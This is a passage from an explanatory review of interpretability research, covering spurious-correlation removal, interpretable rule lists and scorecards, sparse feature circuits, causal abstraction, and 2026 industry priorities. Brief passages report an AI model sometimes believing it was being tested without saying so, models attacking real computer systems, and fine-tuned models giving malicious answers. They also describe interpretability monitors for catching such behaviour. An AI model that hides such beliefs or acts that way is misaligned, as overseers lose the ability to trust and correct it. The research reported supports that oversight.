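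*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) presents GRASP, a method that resembles find-another-explanation and does not need an expert's list of concepts. GRASP trains the model once and finds the main direction in which each set of weights has moved. It then discards the trained model and trains again from the start, removing the component along that direction from every update. If u and v are the vectors that describe the direction and g is the gradient, the new gradient is g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ. The model can still use what it already represented along that direction, but training cannot add to it.

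Researchers tested GRASP on a known problem in which a model trained to write insecure computer code also begins giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary training, 59.1 percent of a coding model's answers to general questions were misaligned, or 4 percent if incoherent answers are left out. With GRASP, both figures were zero, and the model kept 98 percent of its performance on the coding task. In another test, training a model on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts shifted its answers on unrelated political topics to the right. GRASP cut the shift by more than half.

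GRASP assumes that the unwanted pattern causes the largest consistent change in the weights, while the task itself causes many smaller ones. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that GRASP finds the pattern when this assumption holds, and they chose datasets where it plausibly does. If the task caused the largest change, GRASP would remove part of what the model had learned about the task. They therefore suggest that people inspect the directions and judge whether each is worth removing, which still requires someone who knows what a good reason would be.

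Removing a bad influence on a model also does not teach it when that influence is worth following. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that change their answers when a user adds a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". A common remedy is to train the model to give the same answer with and without the hint. They applied four versions of this remedy to two models and found that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The hints used in training came before the answer options, and the effect was usually much weaker when a hint came after them. A test that used only wrong hints placed before the options would have missed both problems, and the models would have seemed to have learned to judge hints well.

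## Models simple enough for a person to follow

The methods described so far infer a model's reasons from its behaviour, or try to change those reasons in training, because nobody can read them from the model. Some researchers prefer models that people can read. They see interpretability as a property of the model itself, which a separate explanation cannot add afterwards.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave the best-known argument for this view. A black box, in Rudin's usage, is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Many explanations of black boxes are simpler models that imitate the original. If the imitation matches the original on every input, people can use it and discard the original. But an imitation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about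 it 10 percent of the time, and Rudin argues that people who cannot tell when it is wrong should trust neither model.

Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations.

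The argument is strongest against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be true without reproducing the model, for example that deleting one word lowers one prediction by 0.6. Rudin would call many such findings "trends" or "summary statistics" instead of explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from 32 institutions, applies the same argument to deep networks and language models. It concludes that a second model built to explain the first is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, though it accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

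Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for tabular data, where each column has a meaning, such as age or number of late payments. People usually accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate, but in a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City, Rudin's team found that the algorithms it tried on a fixed dataset differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Readable models let the power company's engineers spot errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

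### How to build a short model

People have written short rules and point systems by hand for decades. Rudin's aim is to have a computer find the best ones, by minimizing

(share of training examples that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f)

over all models f of some readable kind. The constant λ is the price of length. If λ is 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least half a percent of the training examples to earn its place.

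A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that finds the best list without trying them all. The best list is the one with the lowest total of its error rate and a penalty for each rule, which is 0.005 in this example. CORELS builds lists from the top down and discards any beginning that cannot lead to the best list. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 34 percent, so its total is 0.34 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35 percent of all the examples, that list's total is at least 0.35 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.36. Later rules cannot undo those errors, because the earlier rules have already decided those cases, so the program can drop every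 list that begins this way. With this and other shortcuts, CORELS took about half a minute on a problem for which checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. When it stops, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data.

A scoring system gives points for each item that applies and adds them up. Doctors use hundreds of these systems. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression to whole numbers tends to make it less accurate, so the program RiskSLIM searches directly for whole-number points between −10 and 10. It minimizes the usual logistic regression loss plus a penalty of λ for every item with nonzero points.

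Additive models, such as the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records, replace each item's fixed points with a curve. A curve can show that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, whereas a linear model must change the risk score by the same amount for each additional year. If the curve is a series of steps, the model is a scoring system with a separate number of points for each age band. A program can limit the number of steps just as it limits the number of items.

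### A rule list compared with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They divided the records into ten parts and repeatedly trained on nine and tested on the tenth. In seven of the ten rounds, CORELS produced the following list or one very similar:

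1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. For anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. For anyone with more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. For everyone else, predict no new charge.

The rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between rounds. COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, when the researchers counted its medium and high scores as predictions of a new charge. Rudin reports that COMPAS requires answers about more than 130 factors.

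This result is a good reason to doubt that courts need COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about complex models in general. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues also compared CORELS with complex methods such as random forests, and again found no significant difference in accuracy. But they ran those methods with default settings on the same 13 yes-or-no features, which left a complex model little to discover. All the models were also wrong about a third of the time.

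Credit scoring is a better test because lenders and scoring companies have large datasets and strong reasons to pursue accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes the work of Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. Hoadley tried many ways of making a scorecard more complex, and none improved its results on test data. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had fitted to the same data. In 2018, FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. The team found no difference in performance between readable models and black boxes on the contest data.

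### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin and colleagues explain these results with the idea of a Rashomon set, the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

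R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's loss on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. If the best model gets 33 percent of the examples wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that gets no more than 34 percent wrong.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric argument that a large Rashomon set, the set of models with close to the best accuracy, contains simple models. The argument treats each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If a ball of radius δ fits inside the Rashomon set, it contains a simple model, and that model is accurate because the whole ball lies inside the set. Balls that do not overlap contain different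 simple models, so a set with room for ten such balls has at least ten accurate simple models.

Rudin argues that when chance plays a big part in the outcome, as it does in reoffending or loan default, no model can predict very well and many predict about equally well. The size of this set of models is difficult to measure directly, so Semenova and colleagues suggest trying several different kinds of algorithm on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model.

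The argument depends on the assumption that every complex model has a simple one nearby. If that is false, a Rashomon set could be enormous and still contain only complicated models. Whether it is true depends on the task and on which models count as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as an additive model or an optimized decision tree. Breiman, who believed that accuracy usually required complexity, was probably thinking of linear models and the decision trees that computers could find in the 1980s.

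Developers can also measure the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy for a given task. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) find the most accurate model at each level of complexity, such as each number of items or rules, and plot the results. The curve shows how much accuracy a short model would give up, which is little if the curve soon flattens and more if it keeps improving. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require organizations that introduce a black box to publicly report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

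### A scoring card with four items and with 500

Suppose a lender uses this invented card to estimate the chance that a borrower will default:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Owes more than half a year's income | +1 |
| Has had the same job for three years | −1 |
| Has had a bank account for ten years | −1 |

If s is the total, the probability of default is 1/(1 + e^(2 − s)). Suppose an applicant missed a payment, owes more than half a year's income, has had the same job for four years and opened a bank account last year. The total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the probability is 1/(1 + e⁰), or 50 percent. Without the missed payment, the total would be 0 and the probability 12 percent. The loan officer can understand both this prediction and the whole model, because there are only 16 combinations of answers and six possible totals, with probabilities from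 2 to 73 percent.

Now suppose the card has 500 items. The formula is the same, and each item still has a clear meaning and visible points. But at five seconds an item, one prediction takes about 42 minutes. If the officer makes a mistake on 1 percent of items, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 4 percent with the short card to more than 99 percent. There are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of answers, so nobody can review them all or guess how an unusual applicant will score. In Lipton's terms, the card is still decomposable but no longer simulatable.

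This is why Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable as such. How much time is "reasonable" for working through a model is a matter of opinion, but human limits are narrow enough that a sufficiently large model of any kind will exceed them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* also points out that following one prediction can be much easier than understanding the whole model. A decision tree with ten levels may have 1,024 endpoints, but reaching any one of them takes only ten questions. Rudin makes use of this difference. A lender's model might list hundreds of grounds for refusing a loan, yet a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies. (An applicant who wanted to check an approval would have to go through them all.)

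Short models can still be hard to interpret. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a child's age as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with both measurements on a standard scale. Anyone can do the calculation, but weight increases with age, and the minus sign seems to imply that heavier children are younger. The weight term is there to correct the height term. On its own, the weight term would give worse estimates than assuming that all the children were the same age.

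### Following a rule and judging it

A rule that a person can follow can still rest on a bad reason. Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and frisked. One of its lists predicted a weapon if the officer had reported a suspicious object or if the stop took place on transit authority property, and otherwise predicted none. The second condition may reflect where and how police made stops more than who carried weapons. A certificate of optimality doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the list's length and its errors on the training data. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are not causal models and that people cannot use them to make policy.

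On the right-reasons view, the main benefit of a short model is that it makes a bad reason easier to find and dispute. The recidivism lists do not use race, but like COMPAS they wrongly predict new charges for black defendants more often than for white ones. Because the lists use little besides age and prior offences, the researchers could suggest that this happens because black defendants in the Broward County data were on average younger and had more past crimes on record (4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). People can then argue about whether those records are a fair basis for a decision.

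Conversely, a model can be too large for anyone to follow and still rest on good reasons. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if people can understand its structure, and explainable if they can connect it to what their field already knows. A detailed simulation of the universe performs more calculations than anyone could check, but it applies Newton's law of gravity throughout, and physicists have good grounds for accepting that law. Gambhir and colleagues add that some understanding of the structure is always necessary, because people must identify something in a model before they can compare it with what they know. Physicists can do this with the simulation because they wrote the law into it, whereas a trained neural network comes with no statement of its principles.

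### Images, text and language models

A short list of rules about individual pixels would be useless for recognizing a bird. For images, Rudin instead recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. During training, such a network selects typical parts of the training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies a new image by adding up how closely its parts resemble the stored ones. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. The comparisons are part of the model's computation, so they are not post hoc explanations. But a deep network still calculates each resemblance, so a person may see that two heads match without knowing which features made them match.

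Grote calls this kind of design moderate interpretability, as opposed to strong interpretability, which relies on simple models throughout. He doubts that the strong kind is feasible in much of medicine and thinks the moderate kind is more promising. His main example of the moderate kind is a network for reading mammograms.

Rudin's 2025 essay accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those tasks. A photograph settles whether it shows a chair, whereas two people with identical records may differ in whether they reoffend. This explanation suits photographs better than language models, which learn by predicting the next word. Many words could follow most openings, so the task is noisy, yet large networks are far better at it than any model that fits on a sheet of paper. The more likely reason is that the other assumption fails,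 because no known simple model makes predictions close to those of a large language model.

Some developers therefore try to make part of a language model readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, presents Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Just before it chooses a word, its internal state passes through a layer of concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000 that the developers used to label the training text. The score for a possible next word y is

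score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a remainder that no concept accounts for. This is the form of the scoring card, and the sum is exact. A developer can see how much a concept added to a word's score and can turn that concept down.

Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its lower score could be due to the concept layer, less training, or both. To isolate the layer's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale.

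They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept scores come from a large network that nobody can work through by hand, and a concept's name may not describe everything its score reflects. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The sum would still be correct, but a reader would not know that gender had affected the prediction. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys other designs, including models divided into separate modules and models that activate only a few internal features at a time.

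Other researchers keep large networks as they are and study how they work inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes the case for smaller, more interpretable models seriously, but considers mechanistic interpretability indispensable for understanding language models. This research tries to identify a network's internal parts and what they compute. The paper notes that it has so far explained only parts of processes that are simpler than the models' most advanced abilities.

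## A true account of the computation inside the network

For researchers in mechanistic interpretability, interpreting a model means correctly describing what causes its outputs. Any such description of a large language model will be long, and they do not require a short one. A short account that gets the causes wrong does not count as an interpretation, even if every reader finds it helpful.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

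Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of explanations that researchers often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. A program that learns to imitate people's explanations will write convincing ones, but nothing in its training makes them reflect the reasoning of the model it is supposed to explain. In their example, a judge reads an explanation of a recidivism prediction and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case, since the judge would act on it.

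People cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it looks right, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would follow the model more often when it was right and make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. The Mechanical Turk workers' success with LIME therefore shows that its explanations were useful, but not that they were faithful.

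Jacovi and Goldberg hold models that are supposedly interpretable by design to the same standard. Many researchers had treated attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until others questioned whether the weights were faithful. This warning hardly applies to a four-line rule list, because the list is the whole computation. It matters more for a model such as Steerling-8B, whose concept labels may not describe everything the concept scores reflect.

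Some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Anyone who wants a true account of the computation has to reject this assumption, because different computations can produce the same outputs. For example, a program that multiplies two numbers and one that looks up the answer in a stored table give the same result for every entry in the table. A person has to look inside the programs to tell them apart.

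Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complicated model can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and so loses information. They recommend asking whether the explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

### Changing one feature at a time

To find out what causes an output, researchers change something inside the network and measure what happens. First they have to choose the parts to change. A network's internal state at each layer is a list of numbers, its activations. The obvious parts are neurons, the single numbers in the list, but one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations x as

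x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where each vᵢ is a direction that represents one feature, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Only a few features are active at once, which makes them easier to label. Marks and colleagues applied this to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The uncaptured remainder made up 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations.

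A feature that becomes active whenever a sentence has a plural subject might still have no effect on the verb the model chooses. To check, researchers run the model on "The teacher" and "The teachers" and record the activations. Then they run it on "The teacher" again, but set one feature to the value it had for "The teachers". The feature's indirect effect is

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where x is the original input, a is the feature's activation, a′ is its value from the other input, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value by hand. Here m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". If m is −2 for "The teacher" and the replacement raises it to 1, the effect is 3, so the feature strongly influences the choice of verb. When there is no matching pair of inputs, researchers set the feature to zero instead.

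Testing every feature this way would take too long. A common shortcut multiplies the change in each feature by the slope of m at the starting point. A computer can calculate these slopes for all features together. Like the right-reasons penalty, the shortcut can miss an effect when the slope is zero. In the earlier example of a network that escaped the penalty, changing x₂ from 1 to −1 lowers the logit by 4, but the slope at 1 is zero, so the shortcut would estimate no effect. Marks and colleagues instead averaged the slope over ten points between the two values, which gives an estimate of −3.96 in this example.

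They kept the features with large effects, measured the connections between them in a similar way, and called the result a circuit. To test a circuit C, they held everything outside it at its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything held at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on the task. On choosing singular or plural verbs, circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the performance. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

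To keep the labelling manageable for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does", Marks and colleagues cut the circuit to 86 parts. The result was readable but less complete, with a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of what the model does on the task. It is still informative, and shows two routes. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the end of the clause about the managers carry that information past it.

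### Causal abstraction

Instead of a diagram of 86 parts, people usually want a simpler statement, such as "the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third". Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether such a statement is true. Each quantity in the statement must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must change the output as the statement implies.

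Suppose a network adds 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 6. A researcher thinks a group of its neurons holds the sum of the first two numbers. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, where the group should hold 9, and copies the group's activity into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the account is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. If the output is still 6, the network does not use that group to hold the sum.

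A description that passes many such tests can leave out most of the network's detail and still be true. The tests compare intermediate steps as well as outputs, which partly answers Rudin's objection that a simplified model may match a black box's outputs for different reasons. However, each test requires a hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues designed their search method for use when nobody has one.

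An account of a model's computation can be plausible and predict the right answer, yet still be false. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes research on how the language model Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is eight months after June. The model converts June to 6, adds 8 in a base-10 circuit of 28 neurons that also handles weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. Researchers had expected it to count round a circle, which would give the same answer, because models are known to represent the months as twelve positions on a circle.

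### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also used their method to correct a classifier that relied on the wrong reasons. Their data were short professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could have labelled every example correctly using gender alone.

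The researchers then proceeded in four steps:

1. They found the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on the training data. It contained 67 features.
2. They inspected each feature by reading the passages that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.
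3. They removed those 55 features by setting them to zero.
4. In one version, they then trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the results on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The gender column below shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman), which would be about 50 percent if gender made no difference. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

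| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. After the removal and further training, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, though neither its training nor its correction used any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

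The researchers also compared their judgements with an automatic choice that had the unfair advantage of using the balanced data. This time they removed the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender on that data. Accuracy on profession was again 88.5 percent, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9 percent. Choosing features by human judgement of their relevance therefore worked at least as well as choosing them with data that directly exposed the shortcut.

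This experiment comes closest to directly testing the right-reasons criterion inside a network. People looked at a model's reasons, rejected those that did not bear on the question, and got a model that worked better when conditions changed. Unlike the attribution methods that Dembinsky and colleagues tested, the intervention changed the classifier's behaviour a great deal. The people also supplied information missing from the training data. They knew that gender does not decide whether someone is a nurse, and they could recognize gender features from a large collection of general text.

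The conditions were favourable, however. As in the tests by Ross and colleagues, the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves. The method does not require them to know what the shortcut is, but a stricter test would give the features to people who did not know. Gender is also easy to recognize, and 67 features are few enough to read in an afternoon. A shortcut in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to capture would have had no readable label.

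The same removal failed with neurons. Almost none were readable, so the researchers gave up on judging them by hand. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy on profession rose only to 75.5 percent. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They selected neurons by what activates each one and what it adds to the output. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

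### What an intervention can prove

The experiment shows what happens when someone removes those 55 features from that classifier and tests it on those biographies. Researchers often want to conclude more, for example that they have found "the gender mechanism". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many findings about language models fail to generalise because researchers make causal claims that their evidence does not support. They sort claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

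1. **Association:** activity in a layer predicts whether the model will refuse. This shows that a researcher can read refusal from the layer, but not that the layer produces it.
2. **Intervention:** changing the activity changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. This shows an effect, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get round the model's refusals.
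3. **Counterfactual:** for a particular prompt that the model wrongly obeyed, a certain change would have made it refuse. This does not extend to other prompts without a further account of how the parts of the model interact.

Evidence for a weaker claim about a network's computation does not establish a stronger one. Activity that accompanies a model's refusals may not cause them, because an earlier layer might represent some other concept that affects both, just as hospital treatment connected asthma with survival in the pneumonia records. Researchers can train a small classifier to detect a concept accurately from a network's activations, yet pushing the activations in the direction the classifier uses may not reliably change what the model does. Removing a circuit can suppress a behaviour on one set of prompts but not on another. Automatically written descriptions of features can score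 well even when the structure they describe is random.

Distribution shift is therefore a problem for explanations as well as models. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, how they changed the model, and which other explanations would fit the same results. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can show whether a feature represents sentiment or topic. A further question is whether a network has only one circuit for a task.

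Whether an interpretability method needs to identify causes depends on its use. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can rely on a feature that predicts bad behaviour without causing it, as long as the association lasts. Removing the behaviour, or claiming that a prediction rests on good reasons, requires knowing the cause.

### When the inside of a model supports trust

A correct account of a model's computation can be a reason not to trust the model. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative. An analysis of its internal parts showed that it used actors' names that happened to be correlated with good or bad reviews. Replacing a name often reversed the classification.

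Their example of a trustworthy basis comes from an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not name the disease. The model could have relied on having learned that such words tend to occur together, or it could have used the diagnosis as an intermediate step. The researchers traced which features activated which others and found that the symptoms activated preeclampsia features, which in turn activated features for other symptoms of the disease. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the leading answer changed to "decreased appetite", which fits the main rival diagnosis,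 a disorder of the bile system.

Queloz and Beckmann call a network's internal structure "sound circuitry" when it matches the parts and dependencies of the subject that matter for the task, and handles them well enough to give reliably correct answers. This restates the right-reasons criterion for the inside of a network. Trusting an answer is justified only if the sound circuitry also becomes active in the case at hand, applies to it correctly and controls the output.

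Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A model trained on Manhattan taxi routes sometimes gave physically impossible directions, and its developers concluded that it had not learned the street map. A later analysis recovered an accurate map from its activations and traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, which worked poorly on long trips and detours. In another case, language models contained a circuit that correctly distinguished logically valid arguments from invalid ones, but other parts of the models, which responded to whether the statements were believable, often outweighed it. In both cases, behaviour alone would suggest that the model lacked the ability.

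The preeclampsia trace supports trust only in that type of diagnosis for that type of patient. Queloz and Beckmann think a general procedure, such as Llama's circuit for addition, supports broader trust, as long as the model keeps using it. Like other checks of a model's reasons, tracing requires someone who knows the subject, which is a problem for tasks that models do better than the people checking them.

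### Frontier models in late 2026

Nobody can give a true account of all the computation inside a leading model. For years, this was the main long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which hoped to break networks into readable components and describe how they work together. Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account had proved difficult and the company needed help with present problems. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning is less useful for catching bad behaviour. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have done things such as attacking real computer systems. The team's tools already support monitors that the company runs on models in use, but Lindsey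 does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on them, citing Anthropic research in which pushing a model's activations in one direction worked better than more complex methods. Interest in models' internals has meanwhile grown. According to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, the number of explainability papers at a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology rose from 2 in 2025 to 13 in 2026, mainly because of mechanistic work.

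Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they train two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested even when it didn't say so.

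Because these descriptions are easy to read, it is more important to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model reconstruct the activation accurately, whether or not they are true. A description must carry information about the activation to score well, but the second model could in principle use details of the wording that mean something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

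Queloz and Beckmann accept that frontier models are too complex to reverse-engineer fully, but argue that trusting a specific kind of answer requires only an account of how the model produces it. Researchers don't yet know whether such partial accounts make models safer. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural testing might miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. Many researchers now judge a tool by whether it helps with a particular task. Joshi and colleagues see value in this, but think a causal account is still needed to know when a tool that works on a current test will work on future models.

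## Interpretability defined by audience and purpose

Judging an interpretability tool by whether it helps with a particular task fits a broader view that a model is interpretable only to some audience, for some purpose. An engineer repairing a diagnostic network and a patient deciding whether to accept its diagnosis need to know different things about the network, so an explanation that helps one may be useless to the other.

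### When people need an explanation, and how to test one

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. They objected that researchers often declared a class of models interpretable and relied on readers to know interpretability when they saw it. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, also defined interpretability in terms of an observer, as how far the observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a model or an account of it, and added that people may not understand the information they are shown.

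Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems need no explanation. People rely on software that sorts mail by postal code or prevents aircraft collisions without asking for its reasons, because either mistakes do little harm or engineers have studied the problem well and tested the system in real use. They attribute the need for explanation to incompleteness, meaning that the developers could not write down everything they wanted from the system. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. A system that tracks a missile may be unsure of the missile's position, but engineers can measure that uncertainty and allow for it. They cannot do the same for a goal they left out, as when a system chooses treatments to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking them.

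The pneumonia project had this kind of gap between what its models predicted and what the doctors wanted to know, and reading the asthma rule revealed it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three ways to evaluate an explanation:

- **Real users on real tasks.** If software gives students hints with their homework, researchers can measure whether the students do better on a later test. The comparison should include explanations written by people.
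- **People on simplified tasks.** Researchers can show volunteers an explanation and an input, then ask them to work out what the model will predict, whether or not the prediction is correct.
- **Formal proxies, with no people involved.** Researchers can show that a new method produces models with fewer features than an older one.

A proxy for interpretability is useful only if earlier experiments with people have shown that it correlates with understanding. The penalty CORELS puts on each extra rule is one such proxy. The newsgroup study of LIME tested people, but on a simplified task, because its classifier of posts about atheism served no practical need.

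Different tasks also call for different explanations. A doctor at a bedside may have a minute to read an explanation, while a scientist may have days. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. If so, a test based on which explanations experts like could give higher scores to those that match their beliefs.

### Relevance added to accuracy

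In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) pointed out that errors can enter in two places. The model may misrepresent the world (a failure of predictive accuracy), or the interpretation may misrepresent the model (a failure of descriptive accuracy). They also required an interpretation to be relevant, meaning that it gives a particular audience insight into its chosen problem.

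Murdoch and colleagues give an example in which a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genetic model, but the four interpretations should be consistent with one another. The audience therefore affects which facts about the model an interpretation should include, but does not make a false statement acceptable. The purpose affects which kind of accuracy matters most. Someone checking a model for discrimination especially needs descriptive accuracy, while an engineer may use interpretations only to find features that improve the predictions.

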